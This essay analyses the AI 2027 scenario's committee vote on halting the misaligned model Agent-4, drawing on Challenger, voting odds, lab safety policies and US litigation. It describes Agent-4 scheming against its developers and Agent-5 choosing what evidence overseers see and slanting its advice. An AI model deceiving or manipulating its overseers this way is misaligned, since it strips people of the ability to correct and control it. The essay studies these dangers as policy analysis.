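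Another argument for continuing, given in an appendix to AI 2027, is that even if Agent-4 is misaligned, it can't do much harm in a secure datacenter with Agent-3 watching it. A committee member who accepted this could believe everything in the memo and still vote to continue.

The chief executive then pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise. Agent-4 will get additional safety training and more sophisticated monitoring, and OpenBrain will proceed at almost full speed. This is a clever political move by a human, because it lets unsure members vote for the plan without feeling reckless. But the plan gives the researchers very little. They wanted OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, and OpenBrain keeps using it for nearly everything. The plan has no expiry date and no test that would end Agent-4's work if Agent-4 failed it.

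The slowdown ending contains a better compromise. There, too, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but it locks the memory that the copies share, so they have to write to one another in English, which weaker models can read. Investigators then question isolated copies about their research and get contradictory answers. Within weeks, the company has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Committee members who found the October evidence inconclusive could have supported a restriction like this because it would produce more evidence.

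A pause would have erased OpenBrain's lead, though. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent has caught up by December, as the executives warned, and OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because the government has given it the computing power of its American competitors. The majority in the race ending is therefore right that a pause would give up the lead, but it wrongly assumes that the United States holds the lead, when Agent-4 may hold it instead.

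### The night before Challenger

OpenBrain's researchers bear the burden of proof, as Morton Thiokol's engineers did on January 27, 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch. Thiokol had built the shuttle's booster rockets, and its engineers feared that a freezing night would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. On a conference call, they advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA's managers attacked their reasoning, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

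Thiokol's side asked for a few minutes to talk privately. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch, without giving the other engineers a vote. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

Several participants told the presidential commission on the accident that the meeting had reversed the usual rule. Normally a contractor had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, but that night the engineers had to show that it wasn't, and they couldn't. Their evidence was stronger than they made it look. They had concentrated on past flights with damaged O-rings, and the damage seemed to have happened in warm weather as well as cold. When the commission added the flights without damage, the link to cold became obvious. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four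 flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

Anyone with the flight records could have made that comparison in an afternoon before the launch. The Oversight Committee would also benefit from having someone to do this kind of analysis. It has no staff of its own, so it has to take the researchers' case as presented. If they leave out the most persuasive comparison, nobody else is likely to supply it.

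In some ways the committee does better than NASA. It hears the researchers in person, whereas the officials with the final say over Challenger never heard about the engineers' objection. But the committee's decision is harder. NASA could have waited for a warmer day, while OpenBrain's leaders think that waiting could lose them the future. The committee is also inspecting an AI that, unlike an O-ring, has an interest in passing.

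### How little it takes to change a 6–4 vote

Suppose each of the ten members votes to stop with probability *p*, independently of the others, and stopping takes six votes. The chance that the committee votes to stop is the sum of C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*) for *k* from 6 to 10, where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of ten.

| Chance that each member votes to stop | Chance that the committee stops |
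|---|---|
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 80% | 97% |

If each member's probability of voting for a pause falls from 60 to 40 percent, a pause goes from likely to unlikely. A good presentation or an alarming intelligence briefing about China on the morning of the vote could cause that drop. It doesn't require superhuman persuasion, and no member has to change their mind completely.

In the 50 percent row, the chance of stopping Agent-4 is below one half because a tie is assumed to leave it running, as a committee that can't agree usually leaves things as they are. If the members are undecided, 6–4 votes to continue and to stop are equally likely, at about 21 percent each. The same ten people could therefore produce either ending of AI 2027 by chance.

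Real members wouldn't vote independently, and some of these work for others on the committee. If six of the ten come from OpenBrain and vote with their chief executive, the committee can't stop Agent-4 without his consent. If five do, the government officials can only force a tie, even if they all vote together. AI 2027 doesn't give the split, but "several" officials alongside the company's leadership could easily mean four officials and six people from OpenBrain.

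Members can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same information. Suppose an AI is dangerous and each member, after looking into it separately, has an 80 percent chance of voting to stop it. In the table, the committee then has a 97 percent chance of stopping it, because the members who get it right usually outvote the rest. Now suppose all ten read one briefing, which has an 80 percent chance of being right, and vote as it recommends. The committee stops the AI 80 percent of the time, so ten members do no better than one. If the dangerous AI wrote the briefing, the committee's chance of stopping it is close to zero, and adding members wouldn't raise it.

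Discussion can help a committee catch a flaw, since one member who notices it can explain it to the other nine. But to notice it, that member has to have seen something the briefing left out.

### November: Agent-5 chooses the evidence

By November the committee is close to the last of these cases, because Agent-5 decides what evidence the members see. It does most of its influencing before a meeting starts, so it never has to win an argument against the worried researchers in front of them.

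The committee's decision has also changed, from whether to stop in October to how much more to hand over in November. Agent-5 offers to run power plants and datacenters more efficiently, develop profitable products, help with military research and carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China. It also offers to lobby the US government on OpenBrain's behalf. The officials on the committee approve this plan for an AI to lobby their own colleagues, and AI 2027 describes the whole committee as "jubilant".

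Kokotajlo and colleagues point out in their appendix on persuasion that many important people already believe Agent-5 is trustworthy, and that it can produce support for that belief faster than anyone can produce doubts. Committee members also have many other concerns, such as voters, jobs and the opposition party. Those who voted to continue in October have a further reason not to look closely, since evidence against Agent-5 would suggest they had made a terrible mistake.

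The four members who voted to stop are harder to explain. A few weeks earlier they thought the danger serious enough to risk losing to China, yet AI 2027 gives no sign that any of them objects to Agent-5. Perhaps they do object and are outvoted again, this time by a larger margin. Or perhaps Agent-5's reassuring evidence convinces them, which is plausible if they had voted to stop only because the October evidence was unclear and they wanted better.

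Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind an assessment of their own risks. If those systems are also good at deception, the policy recommends very high standards of evidence and careful thought about whether AI has manipulated the key findings. This advice is sound, but the Oversight Committee would have trouble following it. If its members distrusted everything that had passed through Agent-5, they might have only the alignment team's memos left to read, which OpenBrain has been ignoring for months.

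### Who decides at real companies

Anthropic, a real developer, has more elaborate arrangements in 2026 than OpenBrain, but they give the chief executive a similar role. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission.

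Under Anthropic's rules, if the two executives want to argue that a risk is acceptable because other developers would impose it anyway, the board and the Trust both have to approve. Almost the same argument wins in October. At a company with Anthropic's rules, anyone making it would have to persuade two more groups, including some people who don't work there.

Anthropic also provides for outside reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. They see a nearly complete version of the assessment and publish their opinion of it. At first the policy required this only when a model was extremely capable and the public version left out a lot. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review itself, and it has to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). A review takes about 30 days, though, so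 if OpenBrain had sent out its assessment of Agent-4 on the day of the vote, the reviewers would have responded at about the time Agent-5 arrived.

At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee made up of board members of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation oversees safety. Under terms the company agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can demand safety measures and halt a release, even when the company's own rules would allow it. Its chair is not a director of the business, which makes it more independent than the Oversight Committee. But the terms single out its power over releases, and OpenBrain never releases Agent-4. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the directors can advise him but could hardly overrule him.

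The September accord calls for board oversight at the companies, among other things. A board that meets every few months and reads what management sends it would satisfy that wording, but it would be in much the same position as OpenAI's directors were when they found out about ChatGPT.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

A company can also commit in advance to pause under set conditions, so that a pause doesn't depend on winning a close vote under pressure. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if a model became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready. The version of February 24, 2026 no longer contains that promise.

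Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests were far more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and the federal government was doing little about safety. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that nobody can currently secure a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so will probably take help from the national security agencies.

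The underlying argument was that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were critical at first and then softened. They point out that a footnote in the previous version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors weren't matching them, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would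 have had such serious consequences. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they also think a pause would have alarmed governments in a way that a published report never will.

The point about incentives also applies to OpenBrain. If the rule is "stop if the model is misaligned", everyone who wants to continue has a reason to find the evidence inconclusive. A rule that named a particular test result would be harder to dispute, but Anthropic's experience with its biology tests suggests that useful thresholds are difficult to write in advance.

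The new policy does keep a promise to delay in one situation that looks like OpenBrain's. If Anthropic has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. OpenBrain couldn't meet that condition with DeepCent two months behind. On Anthropic's terms, then, the Oversight Committee would have been free to continue. (It would also have been free to stop. Anthropic added a clarification in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.)

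The argument against pausing because of competitors assumes that the careful developer's AI is safer than its rivals'. AI 2027 shows how that assumption can be wrong. If the leader's own AI is the most likely to take over, a pause stops the most dangerous system. A slower rival might later build something just as bad, as DeepCent does in the story, but the leader would have gained some time to work out what went wrong.

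### Anthropic's delay in November

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic still delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Dario Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose almost 16 percent that day.

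Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the safety community had been criticizing Anthropic more and more, so outside pressure may have helped, as it does in the slowdown ending. Anthropic's decision shows that a leading developer can delay a model without proof of danger and without being ruined by its investors.

But Anthropic was risking less than OpenBrain would. Amodei said American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size, but about 70 percent of OpenBrain's. Anthropic also kept using its existing models while it waited, which OpenBrain couldn't do with Agent-4.

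Amodei doesn't want to leave such decisions to companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposes a law with speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AIs improve themselves without people. Agent-4's work on Agent-5 comes close to that. Under such a law, the committee might never have had to vote, because OpenBrain would have had to show it was within the limit.

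### The committee in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way, and OpenBrain quickly brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They multiply the project's expertise by five and make groupthink less likely. They join the project rather than the committee, so they have no vote, but committee members can now hear from experts who haven't spent the year at OpenBrain. The committee in the race ending has no such outside opinion.

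The committee grows in November and now has five to ten technology executives, some from companies that have merged into the project, and five to ten officials, including the President. The whole committee must approve any change to the document that governs the AI's behavior. Members can read logs of everything anyone in the project asks the AI to do, and so can their AI assistants and their staff, whom AI 2027 mentions here for the first time.

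The logs are meant to stop members from secretly using the AI against one another. They would also make it harder for an AI to tell each member a different story, because somebody could compare the versions. But they record only what the AI and its users wrote, so they would be little help against an AI that told everyone the same lie. The officials now on the committee all work for the President, who is also a member, and they may be no more willing to vote against him than OpenBrain's executives were to vote against their chief executive.

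These improvements all come after the vote, so they can't explain it. The slowdown ending also needs a good deal of luck after the vote. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a version in which humanity could survive even if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment, but gave up because they couldn't make the international politics realistic.

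## Could a court have stopped OpenBrain?

In AI 2027's race ending, nobody goes to court, although a federal judge can order both OpenBrain and the President to stop. Federal judges hold their jobs for life and work for neither, unlike the members of the Oversight Committee, who all work for one or the other.

AI 2027 seems to give the law some power. It dismisses the courts along with Congress in note 28, but in the slowdown ending the government avoids the "legal nightmare" of seizing datacenters from OpenBrain's rivals by getting them to agree not to sue. Fear of the courts also helps persuade that ending's committee to give both political parties equal access to its AI, whereas the law has no similar influence in the race ending.

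The difference may make sense, because courts are much better at stopping a government from harming someone than at making it restrain somebody else. In the slowdown ending, the government takes something from companies that can afford lawyers, while in the race ending it lets OpenBrain continue what it was already doing.

To stop Agent-4, a lawsuit would need a plaintiff the court is willing to hear, a law that OpenBrain or the government has broken, evidence, and an order that someone will carry out.

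### Who could sue?

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with "standing", which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Secrecy makes this hard to show. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 surveillance law. They thought the NSA was probably listening to their calls with people abroad, and some had paid to travel rather than use the phone. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they couldn't sue, because they hadn't shown that interception was "certainly impending" and couldn't create an injury by spending money on precautions.

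Just over three months later, the first document Snowden leaked showed that the government was collecting call records from Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, could now show that the program affected it, and sued within a week. An appeals court accepted its standing and ruled the program unlawful in May 2015, 23 months after the leak.

Before October 2027, hardly anyone outside the silo could sue over Agent-4, because they don't know it exists. The leaked memo changes that, but judges are wary of lawsuits over dangers that threaten everybody and haven't happened yet. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. An appeals court rejected the case two years later because a speculative fear of future harm doesn't count as an injury.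 The plaintiffs in 2027 would have a better case, since OpenBrain's own safety staff share their fear, whereas the collider's physicists had good reasons to think it was safe.

A state would have a better chance than a private citizen. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue the federal government over climate change because rising seas threatened its coast. The majority wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real", and that states deserve special consideration when they try to protect interests such as their coastline. State courts also set their own rules on standing, and many are looser than the federal ones.

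| Possible plaintiff | Likely claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Deceptive practices, public nuisance, or a breach of California's SB 53 | SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation, with no power to shut down a model |
| Rival AI company | The government seized its datacenters without authority | The seizure has to happen first |
| Dismissed researcher | Retaliation | The usual remedy is a job or money |
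| OpenBrain shareholder | Directors ignored a serious warning | These cases take years and usually end in a payment |
| Nonprofit or member of the public | Unfair business practices or public nuisance | Everyone shares the harm, and most of it lies in the future |

No American statute forbids a company to train a misaligned AI, so a plaintiff would have to use a more general claim, such as public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. States have used public nuisance against polluters with some success, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer because it thought the state was stretching the concept too far.

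OpenBrain's lawyers would probably point to its defense contract. AI 2027 gives the contract a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest priority under the Defense Production Act. The act protects companies from damages and penalties that result from complying with rated orders. It doesn't mention injunctions, so a judge could still order OpenBrain to stop, but the two sides could spend weeks arguing about it.

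### What would the judge be allowed to see?

The government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would harm national security if it came out. The Supreme Court recognized this "state secrets" privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows had sued over a bomber crash that killed their husbands, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report because the plane carried secret equipment. The justices upheld the refusal without reading the report. In 2000, a daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report, which detailed poor maintenance but contained very little about the equipment.

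The government can also claim the privilege in suits against private companies. In 2007 five men sued Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, saying it had planned the flights that took them to secret prisons to be tortured. The government joined the case and claimed the privilege before Jeppesen had answered the complaint. The federal appeals court for the western states dismissed the suit 6–5 in 2010. OpenBrain's office is in San Francisco, so the same precedent would apply to it in federal court. If a plaintiff sued in state court instead, OpenBrain could try to move the case to federal court by arguing that it works under the direction of federal officials.

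A leak doesn't necessarily defeat the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government could refuse to confirm the existence of a CIA prison in Poland, although journalists and a European court had already described it. But the privilege is harder to claim for something the government has officially acknowledged. In 2006 a judge in San Francisco let a suit against AT&T over the NSA's wiretapping continue, partly because the government had already acknowledged the program. Congress ended the case two years later by giving the phone companies immunity. In October 2027 the White House announces that OpenBrain had been out of control, so a judge might not accept that the whole subject is too secret to discuss.

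One judge may learn about OpenBrain before any of this. Wiretapping its employees in August to find a Chinese spy would ordinarily require an order from the secret surveillance court, which usually hears only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012, that court denied about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications. This overstates how readily the court agrees, because officials often revise or withdraw weak applications before it rules. Still, in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, and no opposing lawyer had been there to point them out. In AI 2027, the judge would be deciding whether an employee was probably a spy and would have no reason to ask about the model the employee was working on.

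### How likely does the disaster have to be?

A full trial would take too long, so the plaintiffs would ask for a preliminary injunction, which would last until the case was decided. The leading federal case is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), about whether the Navy's sonar exercises harmed whales. The Supreme Court required the plaintiff to show that irreparable harm was likely, not just possible. It also gave great weight to senior naval officers' statements that restrictions on the exercises would hurt training, and it lifted the restrictions.

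This test is badly suited to a small chance of an enormous harm. A judge might conclude, like the skeptical manager in the earlier example, that there is a 14 percent chance that Agent-4 is scheming. That is an excellent reason to stop using Agent-4, but a judge who followed *Winter* closely could find the harm possible but unlikely and refuse to order a halt. The government would also file statements from generals about China, and the plaintiffs would have no access to the intelligence behind them. California's state courts are more flexible because they weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer.

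Judges are less "deferential to POTUS" than note 28 suggests. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency law, about ten months after the first importers sued. But that case was about what a statute allowed, which judges feel competent to decide. They are much more likely to defer to officials on whether Agent-4 is deceiving its developers, which is a technical question about secret evidence.

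### When courts have moved quickly

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' lawyers went to a judge's house the same night. Another judge ruled against Truman three weeks later, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the next day. On June 2, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the companies in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, and Truman returned the mills immediately.

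*Youngstown* would be the rivals' best precedent if the White House carried out its August plan to take their datacenters. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a legal nightmare, with good reason. The plan relies on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government allocate scarce materials and require companies to fill its orders first. Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so the rivals could argue that the President was again taking private property without a law that authorized it.

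The Pentagon Papers case moved even faster. The New York Times published its first article on June 13, 1971. Two days later, at the government's request, a judge temporarily stopped the Times from publishing more. The Times remained blocked until the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, 17 days after the first article. A court can evidently halt an activity before deciding who is right, and it may act more quickly when the Justice Department asks.

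A special prosecutor obtained a subpoena for President Nixon's tapes on April 18, 1974, and the Supreme Court unanimously ordered him to hand them over 97 days later, on July 24. By comparison, a House committee waited more than two years for Donald McGahn's testimony. Nixon released the most damaging transcript in early August and resigned within days. But he had claimed only a general need for confidentiality, and the Court noted that he wasn't claiming to protect military or diplomatic secrets. A President defending OpenBrain would make that claim.

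In all three cases, the important facts were undisputed. Truman had the mills, the Times had the documents and Nixon had the tapes, so the courts only had to decide the legal questions. A judge asked to stop Agent-4 would first have to decide whether the researchers were right about it, which normally takes expert witnesses and weeks of preparation. Even if it moved as fast as *Youngstown*, a suit over an event in mid-October 2027 would end around December 9, when Agent-5 is already advising Cabinet officials. The plaintiffs' best chance would be a temporary order in the first few days.

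### Who would carry out the order?

Truman and Nixon obeyed the courts, but later presidents may be less reliable. In July 2025, the Washington Post found that plaintiffs had accused the Trump administration of defying or frustrating court orders in 57 of the 165 suits in which judges had ruled against it. OpenBrain's executives would probably be more careful to obey than a President, because a judge can fine or jail them for contempt. They would be in a difficult position if the White House told them to continue, and the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department.

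Even if OpenBrain were willing to obey a court order, it might have trouble proving that it had. It would have to switch off 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity, and no judge could check the result. The 2002 settlement of the Microsoft antitrust case dealt with a milder version of this problem by creating a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code and staff. A similar committee at OpenBrain would need people who understood Agent-4 and didn't rely on it.

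A judge who hesitated to shut Agent-4 down could order a less drastic step, such as locking the copies' shared memory, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending. This would slow the company somewhat but let it keep the model, so it would be much easier to justify on uncertain evidence.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Real plaintiffs have already asked judges to halt AI development. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, alleging negligence, public nuisance and violations of the state's deceptive trade practices law. In September he asked for a temporary injunction. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion combines complaints about children's privacy with the Hugging Face breach, the Australian break-in and attempted hacks of US government websites. OpenAI responded that policy should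 cover the whole industry, not a single company.

Uthmeier filed the motion in a state court in Highlands County, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). More than six weeks later the judge still hadn't ruled. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models that autumn, but Walker and Lotz say it had already announced the pause, so the pause can't be credited to the motion.

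On October 14 eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They were Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Most of their allegations concern how ChatGPT treats vulnerable users, but some of the states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models' goals match human values. A similar order against OpenBrain would require the company to prove that Agent-4 is safe, instead of leaving its safety staff to prove that it is dangerous.

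The broadest suit came on November 12, when four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) names the other three as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff ask a court to stop a business practice that breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

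- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

OpenBrain does at least the first two, and does them in-house. That matters because many other safeguards apply only to models that a company releases.

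Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits base their claim to standing on having had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms. A federal court would probably reject this argument, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in a case about an abortion drug, that an organization can't create standing for itself by spending money. But California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument under the Unfair Competition Law in 2023, which may help explain why the plaintiffs chose a state court.

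The plaintiffs have also avoided the problem of secrecy, at least for the first stage, by drawing much of their evidence from public statements by the defendants' own leaders, such as Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes very badly. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) adds that the complaint describes recent cases of models escaping their testing environments. No state secrets claim can remove an executive's interview from the record, though an interview proves much less than an internal test result would.

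No court had ruled on the complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day, and the plaintiffs will probably struggle to win a complete freeze. It isn't obvious that any existing law forbids self-improving AI, so the request for a freeze depends largely on public nuisance, and few trial judges would want to halt five of the country's largest AI developers on that basis. The claim about hacking other people's computers is much stronger, because federal and state laws already prohibit it. That claim could support an order about how companies test their agents, but such an order wouldn't help against Agent-4, which never leaves its datacenter.

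Bot Mutiny mentions another suit, reported by CBS News, with the opposite complaint. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Competitors who coordinate to restrict what they produce can violate antitrust law, so a court might block companies from pausing together.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the executive branch also concerned who controls a model's behavior. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" instead. When Anthropic refused, he declared it a supply chain risk on March 3 under two laws. President Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government.

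Anthropic sued in California, where Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, 17 days after the company filed. She ruled again in August. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety and blocked the President's ban. So a court quickly restrained a President in a dispute about AI and national security.

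But on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinions. The majority read the 2018 law behind this designation as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, even with good motives. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". They also accepted that the need to move fast let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic first and hear its objections afterward.

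Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about sabotage and deception, and she warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The Washington ruling came 206 days after the designation, and appeals in both cases may take years. More important for OpenBrain, the majority gave the government broad powers over a developer whose AI might not do what the military wants. A Defense Secretary who feared Agent-4 could use the same law to remove OpenBrain's software from the Pentagon's systems, and would have a good argument that an AI its maker can't control is a bigger risk than one with published restrictions. But the law leaves that decision to the government, so if the Secretary trusts Agent-4, as he seems to in AI 2027, nobody can use the ruling to make him act.

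The ruling could also make a real OpenBrain less cautious. A developer that refused to let the military use a model it considered unsafe would now have to worry about being labeled a supply chain risk itself.

### What comes out in discovery

If a lawsuit survives the first motions to dismiss it, the plaintiff can demand the other side's documents and question its staff under oath, a stage called discovery. A footnote in AI 2027 quotes a 2017 email in which Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk and Sam Altman about creating "an AGI dictatorship". The email became public seven years later through Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

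The same lawsuit also produced evidence closer to the misalignment memo. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors in the autumn of 2023, shortly before the board fired Altman. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Reporters and employees had spent nearly two years trying to find out why the directors acted, and a lawyer got much of the answer by questioning Sutskever for an afternoon.

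In the copyright cases that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but another judge upheld the order in January 2026. In late November 2025, Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about why it had deleted two collections of pirated books. OpenAI had tried to withhold those messages as legal advice.

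Discovery is usually too slow for the scenario. In federal court it doesn't begin until the two sides have met to plan it, and each then has 30 days to answer a request for documents. A judge can speed this up for an urgent motion, but much of the material would be confidential, and only the lawyers and their experts would see it. The government could also claim the state secrets privilege over the most sought-after test results.

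A more realistic goal would be to stop OpenBrain from destroying evidence. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stayed in force for over four months. A judge in October 2027 could similarly order OpenBrain to keep a frozen copy of Agent-4 from each week of its existence. Complying would require little more than storage, so a judge could issue the order without deciding whether Agent-4 is dangerous. Investigators in the slowdown ending catch Agent-4 partly by questioning copies like these. The order wouldn't stop anything by itself, but it would preserve the copies for anyone who later got permission to question them.

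### Would an agency do better?

A federal agency can investigate without proving standing. Bot Mutiny notes that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission can ask a court to enforce those demands. If it ordered a company to stop using a model, the company would sue, and a judge would have to decide whether the commission had that power.

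The agency is less likely to win that argument than it once was. Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. That year, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what the law means. Congress wrote most of the laws that an agency might use against Agent-4 long before such a system existed, so they are full of ambiguities. An agency that stretched one of them would risk an early defeat, which makes it more important for Congress to write a clear law in advance.

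*Loper Bright* applies to the President's officials too. If the White House claimed that the Defense Production Act let it take a rival's datacenters, the judge would owe that reading no special deference. But the decision concerns what laws mean, and judges can still defer to officials about facts, especially military ones. OpenBrain's supporters would therefore try to argue about China's progress rather than the wording of any statute.

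### Judges use AI too

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders that contained invented material. Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder suit in an opinion that attributed false quotations to real cases. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs in an order that named people who weren't in the case and quoted words that weren't in the law. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT and a clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both drafts had gone out without the usual checks.

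Wingate's order was urgent and temporary, the kind a plaintiff would want against OpenBrain. A judge with thousands of pages about neural networks to read and only a few days to rule would be under even more pressure to let an AI summarize them. That July, the federal courts issued interim guidance advising judges and staff not to delegate core judicial work to AI and to check whatever it produces.

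Some judges use these tools openly. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, an appeals judge in Atlanta, described asking ChatGPT whether putting in a backyard trampoline counts as "landscaping", and suggested that such models could help courts find the ordinary meaning of words. That year UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, published a survey of judges, prosecutors and other court professionals in 96 countries. It found that 44 percent had used AI tools for work, but only 9 percent said their organizations had provided guidelines or training.

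Opposing lawyers spotted the mistakes in Neals's and Wingate's orders within weeks, because anyone can look up a quotation. Agent-5 probably wouldn't make such mistakes. In AI 2027, it influences people by slanting its advice, so a clerk who asked it to summarize the case law might get ten real cases, accurately quoted, with *Massachusetts v. EPA* left out. The plaintiffs' lawyers would notice the omission if they had done their own research, but by December 2027 they might be using one of its products too.

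## Is it plausible that every check fails at once?

The courts don't stop OpenBrain because nobody sues, and each of the other checks fails for its own reasons. Each failure is fairly easy to believe on its own, but the race ending requires all of them between September and December 2027, and a reader could still find that combination far-fetched.

Kokotajlo and colleagues never argue for the combination directly, but their story depends on four premises:

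- Secrecy: until October 2027, hardly anyone outside OpenBrain and the executive branch knows what the newest AI can do.
- Speed: once other people find out, the AI improves faster than they can respond.
- Rivalry: the people who could act quickly don't want to, because they fear losing to China.
- Usefulness: Agent-5 gives such good advice that those who might still object come to depend on it.

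Agent-5 doesn't exist until November, so secrecy, speed and rivalry have to explain everything up to the committee's vote.

### The odds of five failures

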